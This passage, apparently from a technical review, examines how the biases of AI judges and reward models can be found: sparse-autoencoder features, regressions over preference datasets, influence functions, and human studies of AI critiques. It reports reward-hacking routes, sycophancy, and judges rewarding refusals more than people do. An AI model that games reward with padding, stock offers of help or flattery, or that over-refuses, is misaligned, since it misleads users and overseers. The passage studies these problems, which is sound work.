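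A single neuron often helps represent many concepts, which makes it hard to label. Because a sparse autoencoder has many features but can use only a few at once, it reconstructs its input well if each common pattern gets its own feature. But the loss doesn't require these patterns to make sense to a person, and the features come without names. Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on text embeddings, but those features describe the responses rather than the judge.

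### A score that is a sum of features

Researchers usually attach a sparse autoencoder to a finished model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead made it part of the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They built it in three steps:

1. They ran Llama 3 on about a billion tokens of web text, collected activations from the middle of the network at the last token of each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them.
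2. They discarded the upper half of Llama and put the autoencoder's encoder in its place, followed by a layer that gives each feature a weight.
3. They trained the lower half and the feature weights on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while keeping the encoder fixed.

The reward is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by their weights:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

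An invented version with three features could give the boiling-water answers these scores:

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of further help | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Scientific explanation | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| False figures | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | | **1.0** | **2.0** |

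B's lead of 1.0 consists of 0.6 for the offer of help and 0.4 for the longer explanation. The feature for false figures is inactive in B, which suggests that the judge missed the error about Denver. If the feature's activation had been 0.5, B would have lost 0.4 points. With the same activation but a weight of only −0.02, B would have lost 0.01, and the developer would know that the judge had detected the error but barely lowered the score for it. An activation of zero is weaker evidence than a positive one, though, because the encoder keeps only the strongest features, and another feature with an unclear label might respond to errors.

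The real sums are longer. In a version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the autoencoder has 49,152 features, and up to 144 of them are active for each response.

The SARM version built on the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's ordinary reward model, built on a full 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 71.8, ArmoRM scored 66.5, and the best of the other models, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5. SARM's two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. The fairest comparison would be with an ordinary reward model built from the same half of Llama and trained on the same pairs, but they don't report one. When they replaced the encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score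 dropped to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore seem to help accuracy, but this doesn't show that people have understood them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues ran the trained model on RM-Bench, another set of preference pairs, and collected passages that activated each feature. They gave GPT-4o the passages with their activation strengths, and it labeled each feature by describing the pattern in a sentence or two, then graded the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5. The labeled features include one for calculations and programming, which has a positive weight, and one for harmful actions and advice, which has a negative weight.

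Some labels fit their evidence poorly. Zhang and colleagues present one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", and two of its three sample passages fit. The third is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", the kind of offer that helps B win. A developer who trusted the label would conclude that the model rewards ethical answers, when the feature may also reward a stock closing line.

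The researchers tested one feature by multiplying its weight by a constant. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses, using a score from SAFER, a related project on reward models. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and other scores barely changed. In a model that computes its reward as a weighted sum, raising a positive weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active, so the test's useful finding is that the feature was active mainly on the intended responses.

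### Features that move an existing reward model

An ordinary reward model has no such built-in sum, so researchers have to measure what each feature does. Smith and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference data. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of the model's layers, and selected the 2,000 preference pairs on which the model's scores for the two responses differed most.

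Because removing every feature in turn would have been slow, Smith and Brinkmann first estimated the effect of removing each one with attribution patching, a linear approximation. They then took the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, removed each one, and reran the model to measure the change in the score. The final results therefore rest on interventions, but they cover only the features ranked highest by the approximation.

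Removing a feature that was active on "I don't know" raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score didn't change because the feature was inactive there. In a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the model scored it below a joke and a statement that Paris is the capital of France. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text. The model gave higher scores to a correct answer about France's capital when Smith and Brinkmann added "Thank you. No problem!", and it also rewarded telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

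A reader of the post traced one of these habits, penalising links, to the training data. Among the pairs where only one response contained a web address, human labellers rejected that response in 940 cases and preferred it in 199. A reward model that penalises every link will therefore match most of these labels, even though users often need links. A developer can act on this finding by checking or rebalancing those pairs.

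The features rarely accounted for the whole effect. When Smith and Brinkmann removed the three features that responded to the assistant admitting a mistake, the inflated score fell, but not to its original level. Removing the five most important features for web addresses left much of the penalty in place. Some features had seemed important, such as those active on film titles and famous names, but the researchers could not use them to write text that changed the score as expected. Their test prompts were under 100 tokens, so the effects may differ in longer answers.

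### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

The label is usually the least reliable part. GPT-4o writes it based on what a handful of passages that activate the feature seem to have in common, so it can leave out other things the feature responds to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that was very good at identifying Italian places but had been automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labeled "living room", almost perfectly identified English sentences containing that phrase but was not active at all on the French translation, although a developer might have expected the label to cover the concept in any language.

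Developers can check whether a feature's label is accurate. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a language model sees only the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new text. If the predictions match the real activations, the label has captured something about the feature. Zhang and colleagues used an easier test, asking GPT-4o to grade the consistency of the passages it had already seen. Like ArmoRM's, SARM's exact sum shows how much each term added to the score but not what the term measures.

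Sparse autoencoders also lose information, because the activations they rebuild never match the originals perfectly. Smith and Brinkmann found that their autoencoders for later layers reconstructed the activations less well and had less interpretable features. Whatever an autoencoder misses can still influence an ordinary reward model's score, which may be one reason why removing the features left part of the effect unexplained. SARM avoids this problem because its reward depends only on the features. But training SARM's lower layers after fixing the encoder could have changed what the features respond to. Any information the encoder discards is also missing from both the score and the explanation.

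It is also unclear whether these more complex methods work better than simple ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. They tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of standard methods improved results. With plenty of balanced data, adding them made results slightly worse on average. It didn't meaningfully improve results with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either, although sparse probes did perform best on some individual tasks.

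Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning from reward models in *SparseRM*, although they present their method as a success. They picked 256 features that were active more often in either preferred or rejected responses, measured how strongly a language model's activations pointed in each feature's direction, and trained a small network on these measurements. The network has less than 1 per cent of the trainable parameters of a typical reward model. The table compares its accuracy with that of two alternatives.

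| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions, which have no meaning, came within 3 points of the selected features' accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a set of features explains human preferences. The selected features led to better policies than the full activations did, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not edit any features to see whether the score changed, so their evidence about what the features mean is correlational.

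The usual defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are for generating ideas, which accuracy doesn't measure. A commenter asked Smith and Brinkmann whether their method beat reading high-scoring responses and guessing what they had in common. They replied that features suggest hypotheses and help to isolate an effect, for example by revealing that a shortened response has also lost its final full stop. This is plausible, but they had not compared the two approaches.

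Kantamneni and colleagues partly support the defence. One sparse feature led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, and another showed that AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end in a full stop while human texts ended in a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems. They still think sparse autoencoders have a practical advantage, because public tools already supply labels for many features. They describe their study as one data point rather than a verdict on the whole approach, and none of their tasks involved explaining a judge.

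Most of this research also concerns human preferences. Smith and Brinkmann's reward model learned from human labels, and SARM and SparseRM are meant to predict human preferences. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied LLM judges, but their probes learned from human labels too. Like the rewriting tests, these tools should work on a reward model trained on AI labels. But a probe for response quality would still need some labels more reliable than the judge's own. Developers who use a judge through a company's interface usually can't see its activations.

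A developer with access to the activations can combine these methods with the rewriting test. If a feature labelled "ethical considerations" contributes to B's score, the developer can delete the offer of help from B and check whether the feature's activation and the score both fall. If they do, and a placebo edit changes neither, the label is wrong for this response, and the offer of help is the possible reason for the score to investigate.

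## Finding what a judge rewards across a whole dataset

Deleting the offer of help from B shows whether that phrase raised one score, but not whether the judge rewards such offers in general. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs in which the two responses are about equally good but only one ends with an offer of help, and it picks the response with the offer 55 per cent of the time. No single verdict would look wrong, because the responses are nearly tied and the judge could cite a real merit of the winner each time. Even someone who knew to count offers of help would need about 400 pairs to tell 55 per cent from an even split.

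A reward model trained on these labels learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favour of the offer. Since an offer raises the score of almost any answer, training pushes the policy to add one almost every time, not just 55 per cent of the time, unless the KL penalty outweighs the gain. Such tendencies persist in good reward models. Besides the problems with length, Fein and colleagues found problems with overconfidence, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and a preference for the styles of particular models.

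### Turning response pairs into named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for such tendencies without listing candidates in advance. They studied seven preference datasets, and the five they analyse most closely have human labels. These are votes by users of LMArena, a website that compares chatbots, upvotes on Reddit, and annotators' choices in PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Their findings are therefore about people, but the procedure would be the same for an AI judge's labels:

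1. Convert both responses into embeddings of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other. The prompt is left out.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some property and negative if the second does.
3. Show GPT-5 five pairs with large values of a feature and ask it to describe the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis".
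4. Have GPT-5-mini read 300 other pairs and decide which response fits the phrase better. Keep the phrase only if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's values.
5. For each remaining feature, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.

The regression is

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. If the weight β is positive, responses with more of the property tend to win when the difference in length stays the same.

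Only the last step uses the labels. The first four describe what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the paired responses differ, so a developer can check these before paying for any labels. If both responses in every pair ended with an offer of help, the labels couldn't show whether the judge likes such offers. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can be used to study different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

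A phrase can pass the test in step 4 while describing only a small part of what activates the feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average over all features and datasets was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs across a range of feature values.

### How much a few features explain

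The researchers measured how well all the features together predict the human choices and compared the result with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They used the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
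|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67 per cent, which is high for about four active features per pair, but it varies widely between datasets. The feature list covers nearly everything the reward model could learn about the votes on LMArena, but misses most of what it learned on HH-RLHF.

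Movva and colleagues compared the features with 5,000 explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their preferences. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random. This is evidence that the features correspond to things people notice, but not that they capture the direction of people's preferences, because the model that checked the matches was instructed to ignore direction. For example, an explanation from an annotator who liked a remark about AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI".

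The features also need to be stable. The researchers repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, matched each feature to its nearest counterpart, and judged the pairs very similar. Some were, but one pair matched a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information or concrete suggestions". A developer looking for unsafe labels would treat those two features quite differently.

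### What the annotators preferred

Movva and colleagues report each feature's effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, the change for refusing the user's request was −31 points. This is the difference in the first response's win rate between pairs in which it refuses and pairs in which the second response does. Because the order of the responses was random, the refusing response won about 35 per cent of the time and the other response about 65 per cent. The refusing response's win rate was therefore about 15 points below 50 per cent, not 31.

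This was the largest effect on LMArena, and three of the five largest were potentially unsafe. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's response, which often complied. They also voted against responses that avoided sexual content (−14), even when the researchers controlled for refusals. Since every pair has a value for each feature, a developer can list the pairs behind such a result and relabel them.

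HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference on safety, with −14 for engaging with violent or illegal requests. Jokes and informality were also preferred on Reddit and LMArena but dispreferred elsewhere. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and the standard training loss can't represent the disagreement, so opposing preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably.

On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability did badly (−34), although 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. When another user wanted to build a website, the losing response began with the web host's energy supply. But a reward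 model could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in an answer to a question about it.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question (−14), presumably because they wanted an answer. A model trained on these labels could learn to sound certain even when it has no grounds to be.

### The same method applied to AI judges

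An AI judge can label every dataset, which removes the problem of annotators having different tastes. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment and collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They trained one autoencoder on all the pairs, again with 32 features, and compared the judges' verdicts with the human labels.

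They checked each feature's description on 100 held-out pairs with large values of that feature. GPT-5-mini picked the response that better fitted the description, and a permutation test measured how often shuffled values would match its picks as well as the real values did. With 32 descriptions and the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two would pass by luck, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and lowered it to about 0.0016. Eighteen of the 32 passed. However, the check covered only pairs with large values, while the win-rate calculation uses every pair in which the feature is active, including those where the description may fit poorly.

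The three judges agreed with people on 68 to 70.5 per cent of pairs and with one another on about 82 per cent. Preferences that the judges share and people lack would produce this pattern, but so would random errors in the human labels. The features show where some of the disagreement lies:

- For fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing, the win-rate change was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people.
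- Claude was the only judge to mark down responses that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. People and the other two judges favoured them.
- All three judges favoured responses built on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and embracing uncertainty.
- Judges and people alike preferred emotion and empathy to talk of personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven points.

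The first result agrees with earlier research, which found that language models reward refusals more than people do. The third and fourth results would have been hard to guess, and finding results like these is the main reason to search without a list.

Wedgwood and colleagues also used a feature to explain a known bias. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 points more often than people did. The feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, and the researchers think this explains part of the gap. It would if the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused. To establish their explanation, they would need to report the feature's direction in those cases and how often it is active in other pairs.

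Their results on Reddit need more caution. GPT-5.1 judged 10,418 pairs of comments giving legal or academic advice and agreed with Reddit's voters only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The judge may really have different preferences from the voters, and the paper reports that it dislikes legal advice to take matters into one's own hands and prefers longer, more formal academic advice. But if the labels were accidentally reversed during data preparation, the true agreement would be about 70 per cent, the same as on the other datasets. The paper doesn't explain the low figure, and until someone checks it, the reported differences between GPT-5.1 and Reddit users are unreliable.

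The readable features also leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. They predicted GPT-5.1's verdicts with an AUC of 0.61, and the other two judges' with 0.65 and 0.66. A neural network trained on the verdicts, using embeddings of the prompt and both responses, reached 0.81 to 0.84. The readable features therefore captured between a third and a half of the network's improvement over chance. When the researchers extracted features from inside that network, at most 6 of 32 had a description that passed the test. Developers who want an explanation they can read currently have to accept a less complete one.

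### Asking a language model to propose the principles

A language model can also read the pairs and describe what the winners have in common. Findeis and colleagues (2025) call their version of this Inverse Constitutional AI, because it derives written principles from labels, whereas Constitutional AI uses principles to produce labels. The method has a language model propose principles from individual preference pairs, groups similar ones, and ranks them after another round of annotation by a model.

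Movva and colleagues compared these principles with the features their own method found on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. The principles tended to be general, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and none captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses or for headings and lists. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight principles were significant in the joint regression, against four features. The developers of one of the two methods ran the comparison, and counting significant predictors favours whichever method produces narrow, distinct ones.

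It makes sense that the autoencoder's explanations are more general, because it starts from differences that recur across the dataset. A language model reading one pair will propose the reason that stands out in that pair, and a preference that wins only 55 per cent of the time won't stand out in any single pair. But a language model can notice that a figure is wrong, which an embedding would probably not show.

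Proposals are more convincing if someone tests them by intervention. He and colleagues ran their trained explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, discarded the reasons that failed the rewriting test and merged the rest. This left six possible routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The test again had no placebo edit. Fifty pairs are also too few to estimate how often each property matters, but a regression over thousands of pairs can estimate it.

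### Tracing a fault back to individual labels

Someone who already knows that a reward model favours long answers may want to find the labels that taught it to. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if one training pair counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models trained on human labels. The influence of a pair d is

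$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

The last factor, ∇ℓ(d), is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on this pair fastest, so training on the pair pushes the weights the opposite way. H measures how sharply the total training loss curves, and its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. The first factor, ∇L_val, converts the remaining movement into a change in the loss on a small validation set of trusted pairs. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on those pairs.

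The label that ranks B above A pushes a reward model towards favoring padded answers. If the trusted pairs rank short, helpful answers above longer ones, the label raises the validation loss and gets a positive score.

To test the method, Min and colleagues planted errors in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another, 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic ones. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the winning response was concise, and the set for sycophancy had 171 in which it was helpful but not sycophantic. Influence scores separated flipped labels from the others with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. The scores also beat GPT-4o at finding flipped labels, though GPT-4o was only asked which response was more helpful. About 50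 validation pairs gave most of the benefit.

The choice of validation pairs matters much more than their number. When the researchers used pairs with a longer winner instead, the AUC for finding length bias fell to 0.202. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, so the method separated the labels almost as well as before but ranked them in the wrong order. An influence score measures conflict with the validation set, and someone has to decide that the validation set is right. The validation set also has to resemble the training data, because concise winners from a different dataset gave an AUC of only 0.62.

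Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, chose the better response in the 100 pairs the method scored as most harmful and in 100 random pairs, without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs examined | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
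| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged sets contain many more wrong labels than the random ones, so the method works on real data. But over a third of the flagged labels were right, so flipping them all would add errors as well as remove them. The two random sets also differ a lot, 13 against 33, although both come from HH-RLHF. Some of that difference is chance, and some may reflect how hard it is to say which of two similar answers is more helpful.

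In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labels a few hundred pairs and a non-expert who labels thousands. Both add up the same ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weight them differently. Using influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8 per cent. A cheap AI judge could replace the non-expert, but real judges don't have known weights, and two judges may disagree about the ratings themselves.

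The calculation is practical for ordinary datasets. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours with a compression technique that shrinks each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. However, the calculation relies on approximations whose error may grow with the size of the model. Even an exact influence score would explain only where the reward model's preference came from, not why the judge ranked B above A.

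### What a regression weight leaves out

Movva's and Wedgwood's regressions both show correlation, and Movva and colleagues say that their features may not be causes. Both teams control for length, but neither controls for the other features when calculating a win-rate change. Wedgwood and colleagues say they control for the other features, but their formula includes only the feature and the length.

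In an invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally long responses, and one response in each pair ends with an offer of help. That response contains more facts than its rival in 800 pairs and fewer in the other 200. The judge ignores the offer and picks the response with more facts 70 per cent of the time. The response with the offer therefore wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time, and the regression attributes a change of +24 points to the offer, although it had no effect. To remove the error, the regression would need a feature that measures the number of facts.

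A single weight also averages over contexts. The −34 for sustainability combines prompts where the subject was irrelevant with any where it mattered. An AI judge might reward the remark about pasta when the user is cooking and penalise it when the user is studying physics. Because the features leave out the prompt, the remark could then appear to have no effect on the judge's choices. On HH-RLHF, letting the predictor combine the prompt with the response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, so context explains some of the labels there. A single weight also hides differences between annotators. Using prose instead of lists had the largest negative effect on Community Alignment (−48), but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of annotators preferred prose.

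The most serious gap in these methods is factual accuracy. Changing 95 °C to 90 °C in B probably leaves its embedding almost unchanged, and no feature can represent a difference that the embedding does not contain. Both teams therefore removed prompts with an objectively correct answer before they began. This filter would have removed the question about boiling water and most others on which a judge can be plainly wrong. These methods cannot show that a judge overlooks errors, although they can show that it likes offers of help.

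Whether a correlation is causal matters less for predicting what training will do than for explaining the judge. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the judge ignored offers of help, but its labels still favour responses that contain them. A reward model fitted to those labels may learn to reward the offer, because a stock phrase is easier to detect than a greater number of facts. The weight of +24 is then a useful warning about the reward model, even though it is wrong as an explanation of the judge.

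## Whether explanations help people find errors

A warning about what a reward model may learn is useful only if someone reads it and draws the right conclusion. In the boiling-water pair, the reader could find three kinds of error. They could notice that B gives the wrong boiling point for Denver, which is an error in the response. They could notice that the judge is wrong, either because A should have won or because "more thorough" did not decide the verdict. Or they could find the training error behind the judge's behaviour, such as an instruction that rewards detail or a batch of labels that favours offers of help.

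A reader can make any one of these discoveries without the others. For example, someone who spots the Denver error may still think B deserved to win, and someone who rejects the verdict doesn't yet know whether to change the judge's instructions or its training data.

Several experiments with comparison groups show that critiques help people find faults in responses. A few recent studies look at whether people notice when an AI judge is wrong, but most are small or have no group that worked without the judge. The evidence on finding training errors consists of one exercise with four teams and some anecdotes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a judge's explanations help people find these errors.

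### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI. Paid labellers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote down every fault they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

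Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50 per cent more faults than those who did not. Some of the extra faults could have been imaginary, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the lists. Labellers with critiques had found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. The writers considered 71 per cent of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, and 73 per cent of the unassisted labellers'.

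Assisted labellers wrote more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones, although the percentage that were invalid was similar with and without help. They averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per misleading summary, compared with 0.62 without help. The stated rates imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The extra valid criticisms may be worth the extra invalid ones to someone looking for flaws, but each invalid criticism could lower the score of a sound response.

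The conditions favoured the critiques. Saunders and colleagues chose long texts to make the effect easier to see, and told labellers to read only as much as they needed. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the biggest increase was in points that the summary had left out. Finding faults was also easier to help with than comparing answers, the task that produces preference pairs. The researchers tried comparisons first but found them harder to work with.

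The critiques lowered labellers' average score for the model's own summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. Nobody knew the correct scores for those summaries, so the lower scores could be more accurate or just harsher.

A response can still be flawed when a model doesn't criticize it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw. They found a gap between the two abilities and no clear sign that it narrowed in larger models, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques.

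### Critics for code

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on the data it used to train ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to quote passages from a response and comment on what is wrong with them. To get training data, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could tell good critiques from bad ones much more easily because they knew where the bugs were.

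For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same code by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters then scored the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63 per cent of cases when the code had naturally occurring errors, and in over 80 per cent when it had inserted bugs. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

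Preference is a looser measure than the number of bugs caught, since a reader can prefer a critique for its style or length. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. A human rater had already caught the natural errors, so they were probably easier than most for people to find.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's draft. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, although contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs. The contractors who edited drafts therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing false claims.

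A longer critique catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much each extra comment is worth. They don't know which λ would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect data and train a separate policy for every setting, which they considered too expensive.

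CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor checked the response with the help of the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated responses labelled "flawless" without seeing critiques, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating.

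The comparison mixes the effect of reading CriticGPT's critiques with the effect of its choice of responses to check. The first group saw only responses that CriticGPT had selected, while the 6 per cent describes responses rated flawless in general. Suppose CriticGPT had flagged one response in three, including every response that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. Contractors without critiques would then have marked down 18 per cent of the flagged responses. In that case CriticGPT would have helped mainly by choosing what to check, and its critiques would have added little. Having contractors re-rate the flagged responses without the critiques would separate the two effects, but that test is missing.

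This experiment comes close to repairing training data, because each error found is a bad label that someone can replace. But it doesn't show why the first annotator missed the problem, or whether other labels are wrong for the same reason. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but note that it might not, because a critic could remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of its own.

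### Noticing that the judge is wrong

To find a mistake in a judge's score, a reader has to evaluate the response and then the evaluation. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts find such mistakes using EduPanel, an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5, with rationales, on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and rationales, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

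The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. After they removed doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

Participants caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, where catching an error meant rating their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. Participants caught 29 per cent of the planted scores that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. They caught 51 per cent of the scores that were too generous and 40 per cent of those that were too harsh.

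The more often the judge errs, the more likely an expert's objection is to be justified. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, and roughly 59 per cent of the experts' objections were justified. If only 5 per cent of a judge's scores were wrong, the same experts would catch 22 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 scores, but they would also object to 95 correct scores. Fewer than one objection in five would be justified, so a developer would need to check further before changing anything.

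The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21 per cent of them where the judge's score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was right. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who had already scored a video correctly had no reason to change that score when the judge gave a wrong one. The low rate is more of a concern where the judge was right and the expert wrong, because experts who didn't revise kept a wrong score after seeing the right one.

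On scores nobody had tampered with, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the judge's output. However, the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the judge's comments. Measured against the experts' own first scores instead, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group of experts rescored the videos without the judge, so some of the improvement may have come from scoring them a second time.

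In one case, the AI judge EduPanel flagged a video on cell division for placing the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

### Checking the location and the reason separately

An AI judge can correctly flag an error and still misdescribe it. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) studied this in critiques of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The agents either served simulated customers or wrote code to analyse data. AI judges flagged steps as mistaken and explained why. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then decided whether each critique was right about the location of the error and about the reason.

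| Judge | Critiques | Right location, right reason | Right location, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

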